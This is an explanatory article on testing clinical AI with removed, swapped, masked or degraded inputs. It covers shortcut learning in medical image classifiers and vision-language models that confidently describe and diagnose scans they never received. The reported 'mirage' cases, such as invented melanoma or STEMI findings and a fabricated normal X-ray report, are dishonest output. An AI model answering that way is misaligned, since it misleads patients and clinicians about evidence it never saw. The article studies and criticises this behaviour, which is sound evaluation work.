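# Missing-input and corrupted-input tests for clinical AI

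## What it means for a clinical AI system to use its input

A clinical AI system is a program that takes data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a heart tracing or a typed history, and returns something a clinician can act on. In missing-input and corrupted-input tests, a tester removes an input such as a scan, replaces it with another patient's, hides part of it or degrades it, and records what the system returns. Testers do this because a system can do well in an ordinary evaluation without using the scan it is meant to read. Most of the work so far concerns medical imaging.

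A patient photographs a mole and sends the picture to a chatbot with a question. The upload fails without an error message, so the chatbot receives only the question, but its reply suggests melanoma. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario like this to illustrate what it calls a mirage, which is an answer that describes an image the model never received, with no sign of doubt. The image can also be lost out of the patient's sight, for instance inside a chain of programs that pass work to one another. In Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi also worries about a batch of uploads in which a few files are corrupt or missing and the model gives no hint of it. The right response in all these cases is abstention, which means declining to answer and saying why.

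### Image-only devices and vision-language models

Whether a system can answer without its scan depends partly on how it works. An image-only device takes an image and returns a score, a label or an outline. DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the US regulator (the FDA) has cleared for sale, appears to be one. It detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). A model of this type does fixed arithmetic on a grid of pixel values, so it cannot run without an image file, but it will produce an ordinary-looking score from a black rectangle of the right size unless somebody has written a check to stop it.

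A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Typically, the software turns both into one sequence of numerical tokens, and the model continues that sequence with words. Removing the image shortens the sequence, but the software doesn't crash and the model can still answer.

Software that drafts radiology reports is bringing this ability to produce text into hospitals. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers Aidoc's First Read, which generates preliminary report text from chest radiographs. The company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes a product that reads the current image alongside earlier images, the clinical history and old reports. This product is a useful example because it has so many inputs besides the current scan. The designation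 does not permit sale, and Harrison.ai's device remains investigational.

### From scanner to report

A hospital image passes through several machines before any model receives it. Erdal, Laugerette and colleagues (2023), in *AI Algorithm Deployment and Utilization*, set out the route for a Siemens Healthineers chest X-ray product in a research test environment at Mayo Clinic Florida:

1. The X-ray machine sends its images to a router, which files them in the picture archive (PACS).
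2. If the examination code matches one of a short list of chest X-ray codes, the router sends a copy to a gateway.
3. The gateway strips out the patient's identity and forwards the images to the model, which runs in the cloud.
4. The result comes back to the gateway, which restores the identity.
5. The router passes the result to a viewer. For a finding such as a collapsed lung, it can also trigger a message that moves the examination up the radiologists' worklist.

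Image files can be lost during their first transfer. *Understanding Scanner Utilization With Real-Time DICOM Metadata Extraction* attributes such losses to network overload at the archive and to incompatible equipment from different vendors. (DICOM is the standard format for medical images; each file has a header of descriptive tags.) Sometimes a scan is missing only a slice. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning*, a paper on radiotherapy, attributes missing slices to faulty transfers from the CT console and to reconstruction errors. The outlines of tumours or organs are then incomplete where slices are missing.

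The routing step can send the wrong images to the algorithm. A single CT study may hold quick positioning views, the main volume, versions of it in other planes and several reconstructions. The tags that tell them apart are often incomplete or ambiguous, as *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* explains. Five radiology societies describe the same problem in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, and suggest using a separate imaging model to identify what each series contains, so that the right slices from the right patient reach the right algorithm. Later, a mistake in removing and restoring patient identities could attach one patient's result to another's record.

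Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a routing fault at Mayo Clinic that was easy to spot. Somebody changed the description of an MRI series, the routing rule no longer matched it, and the algorithm that maps nerve fibres stopped receiving scans. Without scans it produced no output, so its weekly run count fell to zero and the monitoring team noticed. If a vision-language model had been in its place and the text of each request had still arrived, the model could have kept running on the text alone, and the run count might not have changed.

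An image can lose quality during capture, when patients move and scanners produce noise, and during preprocessing, which resizes, crops and rescales the image to fit the model and may discard detail. *Artificial intelligence for ophthalmic vessel segmentation*, a review of eye imaging, recommends checking the image's type, focus, illumination and motion, and which eye it shows, before the model runs. Images outside the validated range should be sent to a person or rejected.

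In the Florida setup, processing an image could end in success, an execution error, or a refusal because the input was unsupported, for reasons such as image type, patient age or other header attributes. Header checks are useful, but they do not test the pixels, so a black frame with a correct header would pass. Cook and colleagues similarly distinguish technical failures, which produce no output, from algorithmic failures, in which the code finishes but the output is unusable, for example because the region of interest is in the wrong place. Automated alerts can detect technical failures, but a person has to check the output to find algorithmic ones.

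That person is usually the radiologist, who may be looking at a different copy of the scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, calls for the AI analysis to be complete and available in the archive before human reading starts. The radiologist therefore opens the scan with an AI result beside it. If the scan was damaged only on its way to the model, the radiologist sees an intact image and may have no sign that the AI analysed a damaged one.

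### Three failures

These faults in transit matter because of how a model responds to them, and it can go wrong in three separate ways.

A model **ignores its input** when its answer would be the same whatever the scan showed. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) defines this exactly with a quantity $G$, which is zero if and only if the model's distribution of answers does not change with the image. Real models can have any value of $G$ above zero, so a model can ignore its input to a greater or lesser degree.

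A model's answer can depend on the scan but on the wrong part of it. The model then relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not evidence of the disease. Suppose the emergency department's X-ray machine prints a small tag in the corner of each film, and emergency patients are sicker than others. A model can do well by finding the tag. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* that learning algorithms use whatever signals are available to get the best performance on the dataset in hand.

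A model can use the right part of a clean image but make errors when the image is noisy, blurred or incomplete, often without warning.

### Why accuracy cannot tell them apart

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 chest X-rays, each paired with the same question, "Is there fluid around the lung?" The correct answer is "yes" for 900 of them and "no" for the other 100. The table gives invented results for four systems.

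| System | "Yes" cases it gets right (of 900) | "No" cases it gets right (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the fluid, on good and poor images | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Answers "yes" every time | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Reads the tag in the corner | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Reads the fluid, on clean images only | 810 | 90 | 90% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and it is the same for every system in the table. The usual medical measures, sensitivity and specificity, distinguish the systems somewhat better. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, which for the system in the top row is 810 of 900, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 90 of 100, also 90%. The system that always answers "yes" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, which makes it easy to identify.

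Most image models return a continuous score, so sensitivity and specificity can be calculated only after someone chooses a cut-off, or operating point, as Kelly and colleagues note. Lowering the cut-off makes the model flag more people, both sick and healthy. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. The test set above contains 900 × 100 = 90,000 such pairs. A system that gives every case the same score ties on all of them and gets an AUC of 0.5, equivalent to guessing, while a perfect ranking gets 1.

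None of this separates the top row from the bottom two. The tag reader has the same sensitivity and specificity as the system that finds the fluid, and with suitable scores it would have the same AUC. The fragile system matches them because the test images happened to be clean. Even a model that ignores the image can escape notice if it guesses better than a constant "yes". If the questions vary, for example, it might pick up hints in their wording and also reach 810 and 90. To tell these systems apart, the evaluation has to change the input.

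### Four tests

A removal test runs the system with an input absent or replaced by a blank, and records whether and how it answers. In the notation of *Mirage Probes* (2026), the tester compares a model $M$'s response to an image $x$ and a question $q$, written $M(x,q)$, with its response to the question alone, $M(\varnothing,q)$. The comparison is necessary because a single answer given with the image present doesn't show whether the image mattered. It is still only a proxy for whether the model uses the image, because on an easy case a model that reads the scan and a model that guesses will give the same answer.

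Removing the input directly tests whether a model ignores it, but a system can pass with a simple check for blank images. A uniform blank has the same value at every pixel, which one line of code can detect. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) therefore tests a model on the same question with the relevant image, with a blank or pure noise, and with a real but unrelated image, which a check for blanks would miss.

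This last condition is close to a swap test, which replaces the patient's image with another patient's and records whether the answer changes as it should. If the replacement is another chest X-ray, the answer should match the new X-ray, even if the original patient's notes suggest otherwise. If the replacement is a picture of a foot, the system should decline to answer a question about the lungs. Swapping also suits image-only devices, which have no question text to answer from and may not produce an informative result when given a blank image.

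A system that relies on the film's tag can pass a swap test because the tag moves with the film. Exposing it requires region masking, which hides either the region that holds the disease or everything else and measures performance again. When the lungs and the space around them are hidden, a sound system should do no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. When only that region is visible, it should do nearly as well as before. A system that relies on the tag does nearly as well as before with that region hidden and falls to about chance with only that region visible.

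A corruption test checks whether a system breaks when input quality falls. It degrades the input with noise, blur, motion, or missing slices in measured steps, and records accuracy and warnings at each step. Some decline is unavoidable, since a sufficiently blurred scan no longer contains the answer, so it matters whether the system warns or abstains before its accuracy drops. A model that ignores the image will have the same accuracy at every level of corruption, so steady accuracy is a good sign only if the system has already passed a removal or swap test.

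### When the answer is right without the image

A model that answers correctly without the scan is not necessarily at fault, because age, symptoms and the reason for referral all predict disease. Human readers also use symptoms, earlier images and blood tests, as the Royal College of Radiologists points out in its draft, and Harrison.ai's software takes some of the same information as input. If a patient is referred to check whether known fluid around the lung has drained, it is reasonable for a model to assign fluid a higher probability before it receives the film.

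A reply becomes misleading when it presents that expectation as something visible on the film. Siddharth Vohra, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked models about medical images that he had deliberately left out. Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, reports that some replies contained a diagnosis the model had invented from the patient's age, sex and race. Age may be a good reason to worry about a mole, but it cannot show what the mole looks like. Asadi and colleagues add that the usefulness of context does not justify relying on it in a benchmark meant to measure visual understanding, because if a model can score highly from text alone, the benchmark is measuring something else.

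One measure of the scan's contribution is image gain, which is accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it on the same cases. In the test set above, answering "yes" every time already earns 90%, so even a perfect reader could gain only ten points over that baseline. A small gain may therefore reflect the questions rather than the model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* frames the issue as how much information the image carries about the answer once the question is known. Where the image adds little, a model loses little by ignoring it. Cases where the history and the scan suggest conflicting answers reveal more about whether the model uses the image.

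## Known shortcuts in medical image classifiers

A case at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York closely resembles the earlier example of the emergency department's printed tag. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to tell whether a portable chest X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. It classified all 6,254 test films correctly. The team understood why only after looking through the films. The emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines, and its films were archived with inverted greys and distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia detector could do slightly better by recognising the department.

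### How a shortcut forms

Developers train an image classifier by running labelled images through it and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Training favours any feature that correlates with the label, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to one machine, the lettering that machine prints on its images will correlate with the label.

Shortcut features are often easier to learn than the disease. A metal letter in the corner of a film looks nearly the same every time, while pneumonia varies in shape and position and can be faint. Zech and colleagues note that developers often shrink an X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which can erase fine signs of disease, but a large letter is still visible at that size.

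The test set usually has the same flaw as the training set. Developers typically split one collection of images at random, so if the imaging machine is correlated with the disease in the training images, it will be in the test images too. Unlike an overfitted model, which memorises its training images and does badly on new ones, a model that relies on a shortcut does well on new images as long as they come from the same collection.

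### The hospital an image came from

The main experiment by Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone.

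The pooled figure is higher than either of its parts because most comparisons in the pooled test set are between films from different hospitals, and knowing which hospital each film came from is usually enough to rank them correctly. Scoring every film with its hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. Going by the hospitals' overall rates, about 92% of the pneumonia films in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about 20% of the other films. In a random pair with one film of each type, the probability that the pneumonia film is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH is 0.92 × 0.80, or about 0.74. The hospital score ranks all these pairs correctly. In another 0.25 of pairs, both films come from the same hospital and tie. Ties count half, so they add about 0.12, for a total of 0.86.

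A model can exploit this only if it can recognise the hospital from the pixels. A separate network did so for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. The metal letters that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but the network did not need them. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corners would not have removed the shortcut.

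To check that pneumonia models use the hospital as a shortcut, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC on Indiana films |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
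| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, and the model did about as well in Indiana as at home. The more unequal the rates, the better the model appeared to perform at home. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so the estimates in the right-hand column are imprecise, but the gap between the columns was statistically significant in all four sets with unequal rates. This is stronger evidence than the drop in Indiana alone, because the researchers changed the strength of the shortcut and the results changed with it.

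The problem was more extreme in COVID-19 classifiers. Several teams took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this type using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks had the same gap. The original models still had the gap when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes it unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see.

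The team then used saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction, to look for the features responsible. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers, added arrows and the image edges. To test the markers, they swapped them between a positive and a negative film. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative source lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the film also raised the odds, since patients in the two sources were positioned differently.

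More careful data collection did not solve the problem. When DeGrave and colleagues trained models on positive and negative films from the Valencia region alone, the models again performed well on films from that region and poorly on films from elsewhere. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that models could still use differences between the data sources after researchers removed the large age differences between groups, avoided low-resolution images taken from PDFs and cropped each film to the lungs. One possible explanation is that a hospital may keep one X-ray machine in its COVID-19 ward, so models can infer the diagnosis from characteristics of that machine's images.

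According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and Frances Koback trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models were surprisingly accurate, although the knee could not plausibly reveal either habit. This works as a control experiment because, if the anatomy contains no information about the label, the models must be using something else. The researchers point to differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site. They had only marginal success in removing such signals, because when one was removed, a model would start using another that it had not used before.

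### Treatment that has already started

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. It is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing model for the NIH chest X-ray collection. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every collapsed-lung X-ray in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them.

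The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for films with a drain and 0.77 for films without one. Detection matters most for patients without a drain, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill and patients with a drain have already been diagnosed.

A hypothetical test set shows how the overall AUC hides the weak result. The set contains 1,000 films without a collapsed lung and 100 with one, and 80 of those 100 have a drain. The AUC compares each film that has a collapsed lung with each film without one, which makes 100,000 pairs.

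| Collapsed-lung films | Pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with a drain | 80,000 | 75,200 | 0.94 |
| 20 without a drain | 20,000 | 15,400 | 0.77 |
| All 100 | 100,000 | 90,600 | 0.91 |

Four fifths of the overall AUC comes from patients who were already treated. (The paper reports an overall AUC of 0.87 rather than the 0.91 calculated here, possibly because it used different comparison films for each group.) Suppose the hospital picks a cut-off that flags 100 of the 1,000 films without a collapsed lung. The model might then catch 66 of the 80 cases with a drain and 8 of the 20 without. Its sensitivity would be 74% overall but 40% for untreated patients.

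A program that detected only drains would score nearly as high. If none of the other 1,000 films contains a drain, the program ranks all 80,000 pairs in the top row correctly and ties on the remaining 20,000, which gives an AUC of 0.90. It would be useless in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains.

Subgroup analysis, which calculates results separately for each type of patient or image, exposes this if somebody knows which subgroups to check. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find them. Experts can list and label the subgroups in advance, which is slow and misses any they did not think of. Experts can also look for patterns in the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but they may overlook rare ones. In the third method, software clusters the images by the features the model extracts, and a person checks the clusters with the most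 errors. Clustering worked well on the collapsed-lung data, where 17% of the films in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed on a set of bone X-rays, where the two clusters had almost the same share of images with metal hardware.

The easiest subgroups to check are those defined by information already on file, which usually includes age and sex but not whether the patient has a chest drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the more general point that clinically relevant failures don't always match the metadata developers have. Poor performance on a subgroup also doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reanalysed a hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues and found that it detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones, which may just be harder to see.

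### Ink and rulers on the skin

Skin images often contain objects that a doctor added. Kelly and colleagues cite an algorithm that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers were more common in pictures of cancers.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a similar effect in a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 malignant, with and without violet ink from a surgical marker. They also cropped the marked images to remove the ink.

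| Images | False alarms among 107 benign moles | Specificity | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 | 84.1% | 95.7% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 58 | 45.8% | 100% | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 3 | 97.2% | 100% | 0.993 |

Because the moles were the same each time, differences between patients cannot explain the extra false alarms. The researchers suspect that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training. The AUC fell only slightly, much less than the specificity, because ink raised the scores generally. Malignant moles still mostly ranked above benign ones, but far more benign moles crossed the cut-off.

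*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial product, FotoFinder's Moleanalyzer-pro, on images of 130 moles with digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers. Four of the six bars cut specificity from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the software flagged every benign mole as malignant. With one bar, the AUC fell to 0.520, which is close to guessing.

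These tests are therefore direct evidence that authorised software, at least in Europe, has used shortcuts. The software performed well on clean images in both tests, so it was also using the moles themselves, and its reliance on shortcuts should not be overstated. Both tests are more than five years old, and current versions may behave differently. Still, a clinic that routinely photographed moles beside the wrong kind of ruler could have had a very high false alarm rate with an authorised product.

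### Scanners, urgent orders and patient traits

Hospital routines can leave traces in an image that are harder to spot than ink. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fracture, five patient traits and 14 details of hospital process. The networks predicted all 20 to some degree, with an AUC of 1.00 for identifying the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. A model given no image, only the process details known when the X-ray was taken, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

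To find out what the image model relied on, the researchers kept all 207 fracture films in the test set and changed the comparison films. If the fracture patients are older than the comparison patients, for example, a model can score better by estimating age. Choosing comparison patients of similar age removes that advantage.

| How the researchers chose the comparison films | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
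| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, priority and other process details | 0.52 |

In the bottom row, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). It had apparently learned very little about fractures themselves, and a good deal about which patients get hip fractures and how the hospital handles those patients.

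The same procedure gave a different result for the hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues. Its AUC was 0.99 with random comparison films and still 0.99 after full matching. There were fewer recorded variables to match on, so an unrecorded shortcut could have survived, but because the AUC barely changed, it's reasonable to think the model relied mostly on the bone's appearance. Even when a hospital's scanners and routines offer a shortcut, a model may not depend on it.

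Patient traits are a less obvious problem than scanners, because old age and a recent fall really do make a fracture more likely. But if the model's score partly reflects a trait the doctor already knows about, such as age, and the doctor then adjusts for it, that trait counts twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a simple formula that treated the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but a doctor can't correct for it without knowing what went into the score.

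### What external validation can miss

External validation means testing a model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. It is a good way to catch shortcuts specific to one hospital, and it exposed those in the pneumonia and COVID-19 models. It was once rare. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of AI for medical imaging had done it.

Testing a model at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the new hospital does not share it. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in both their own data and the outside data. If men have COVID-19 more often than women in both places, a model that relies partly on sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital. Beam direction can have the same effect, because staff often X-ray very ill patients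 in bed, from the front. The COVID-19 models also relied on patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative films in both datasets.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They measured a loss of half that performance in the outside data, and argue that shared shortcuts could account for some of what remained. The argument about shared shortcuts is weaker because, although they showed that the shared signals were available and that the models used positioning, they did not measure how much of the remaining accuracy each signal supplied.

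Chest drains are probably the clearest example of a shortcut that works across hospitals. Doctors everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs, so a model that detects the drain instead of the collapse might do well at every hospital that tested it on archived images. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that models exploiting common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still have little clinical use. Adding more hospitals to the test would not reveal this problem, but testing on patients who have not yet been treated would.

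The external result can also be hard to interpret on its own. The pooled pneumonia model scored 0.815 in Indiana, slightly above its results within Mount Sinai and within NIH. A buyer who saw only that number would have little reason to suspect that the model's score of 0.931 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data depended so much on recognising the hospital. A fall in performance does not always indicate a shortcut either, because hospitals also differ in how they label films and how severe their cases are.

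DeGrave and colleagues recommend explainability methods, such as saliency maps, as a further check before clinical use. These methods can suggest where to look, but a saliency map may highlight the right part of the image while the model uses the wrong feature within it. *Mask of Truth* demonstrates this limitation in eye photographs, where hiding parts of the image also revealed no sign of a shortcut. Swapping the marker or matching the patients gives firmer evidence because it changes the suspected feature and measures the effect on the result.

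### Shortcuts in foundation models

Most of these studies date from 2018 to 2021, when researchers typically trained a network on one or a few collections of labelled images. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many images for general use. The model converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a developer can train a small classifier on the embeddings for a particular diagnosis. If the embeddings encode which hospital an image came from, every classifier trained on them can learn the same shortcut.

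*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models on microscope images of tumours. For each image, the researchers found the images with the most similar embeddings and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many came from the same medical centre. For nine of the ten models, the centre had more influence than the cancer type among the 200 nearest images. The exception was Virchow2, but its embeddings still contained information about the centre, since images from the same centre tended to lie close together.

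This does not mean that a cancer classifier built on these embeddings will use the centre. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, express the underlying condition as

$$I(E;A\mid Y)>0,$$

where $E$ is the embedding, $A$ is an attribute such as sex or hospital, and $Y$ is the diagnosis. The quantity $I$ is the information that the embedding carries about the attribute once the diagnosis is known. If it is above zero, somebody could look at the embeddings of patients who all have the same diagnosis and still do better than chance at guessing the attribute. That makes a shortcut possible. For a classifier to benefit from it, the attribute also has to go with the diagnosis in the training data, as the hospital did in the lopsided pneumonia sets and did not in the balanced one.

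Cajas and colleagues found more modest evidence in chest X-rays, and it concerns patient groups rather than hospitals or scanners. They applied 13 detection methods to embeddings from several models, some built specifically for radiology, to look for sex, age and race. In one collection, six to eight methods detected sex in each model. However, three of the 13 methods also detected a shortcut in artificial data that contained none. Without those three, three to five of the remaining ten detected sex in the first collection, and two or three did in a second.

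## Why vision-language models answer without the image

An image classifier can only use shortcuts in the pixels, but a vision-language model also receives a question and often a patient history, either of which can be enough to predict the answer. Asadi and colleagues measured how well the leading models of late 2025 performed with that text alone.

### Two hundred questions with no images

The Phantom-0 test set has 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and skin lesions to licence plates and circuit diagrams. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" Researchers sent each question as plain text, with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 classified each reply by whether it mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

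The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide that did not exist, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in convincing anatomical detail.

The judge may have overcounted mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* used the same judging template with a smaller judge model and compared its labels with human ones. The judge caught 96% of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed that only 48% of the replies it flagged were mirages. Some of that disagreement probably comes from replies that described a wrong image, which cannot happen in Phantom-0, so the error there may be smaller.

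Small changes in wording had a large effect. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The models' public chat pages detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces did, which suggests that the companies had added safeguards there. A line stating that the message had one attachment seemed to switch those safeguards off. Hospital software would normally use the programming interface, and might well add such a line automatically even if the file had been lost.

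### The skew towards serious diagnoses

To see which diseases a model invents, the team told Gemini-3-Pro that an image was attached, without attaching one, and asked for a description and a final diagnosis. They repeated this 200 times for each of five image types: a mole, a heart tracing, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and replies that gave no diagnosis were both among the most common results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, were among the most frequent.

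This is good evidence that a lost image can lead to a false alarm, but weaker evidence of a general bias. The experiment covered one model, and the prompt asked for a diagnosis, which makes naming a disease a more natural reply. Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. In one Phantom-0 example, GPT-5 wrote a formal report describing a chest X-ray it had never received as normal.

### High scores without images

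Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six public benchmarks with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks were medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level clinical questions). The mirage score is accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. Each model's average mirage score was between 70% and 80%. Scores on the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

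These percentages need to be compared with chance, because the VQA-RAD questions have yes-or-no answers and random guessing gets half of them right. A model with 75% accuracy with the images would get a mirage score of 67% just by guessing without them. The prompts also told the models to choose an answer, so a model that might have declined in ordinary use had little opportunity to do so. A high mirage score shows that a benchmark doesn't require the images, but not that the model would fail to tell a doctor that a scan was missing.

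The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the images was greater than the extra accuracy the images added, which means every mirage score was above 50%. The paper's later counts don't quite support this. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, which gives a mirage score of 47%. Its mirage score on MedXpertQA-MM was 49%. The counts may come from a separate run with different settings, and they don't change the general finding.

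Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, was trained on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the frontier models, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have already learned the answers.

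The comparison with radiologists favors the small model, which was trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's own style and could learn how the question writers phrased true and false options, something a radiologist's training doesn't include. The experiment proves that ReXVQA's text contains enough information for a model to beat an expert score, but not that frontier models get their scores the same way.

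### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark designers already knew that models could answer some questions from the text alone. A common way to find these questions is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with "mirage mode", in which the model gets the same question but isn't told that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark covering 30 academic subjects, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23 subjects, higher in guess mode in five, and the same in both modes in two.

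The team suggests that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the visible clues. When it proceeds as if there were an image, it also draws on hidden patterns in how the benchmark was built. Naming the benchmark in the prompt increased Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy, which supports this explanation. But the cause of the drop is uncertain, because the guess prompt also asked for a written reason and the team tested only one model.

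The practical lesson is more certain. A designer who relies on guess mode will probably underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, avoids this problem by not telling the models when it has removed an image.

### The B-Clean filter

B-Clean, the team's method for repairing an existing benchmark, runs every model without images, removes each question that any model answered correctly, and compares the models with images on the remaining questions. The table shows accuracy before and after filtering.

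| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The filter removed about three quarters of each benchmark, and the order of the models changed on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. But it also removes questions that a model got right by luck. The two medical benchmarks in the table offer five options per question, so three models guessing independently and at random would all miss a given question with probability $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. The filter would therefore remove nearly half the questions even if the text contained no clues.

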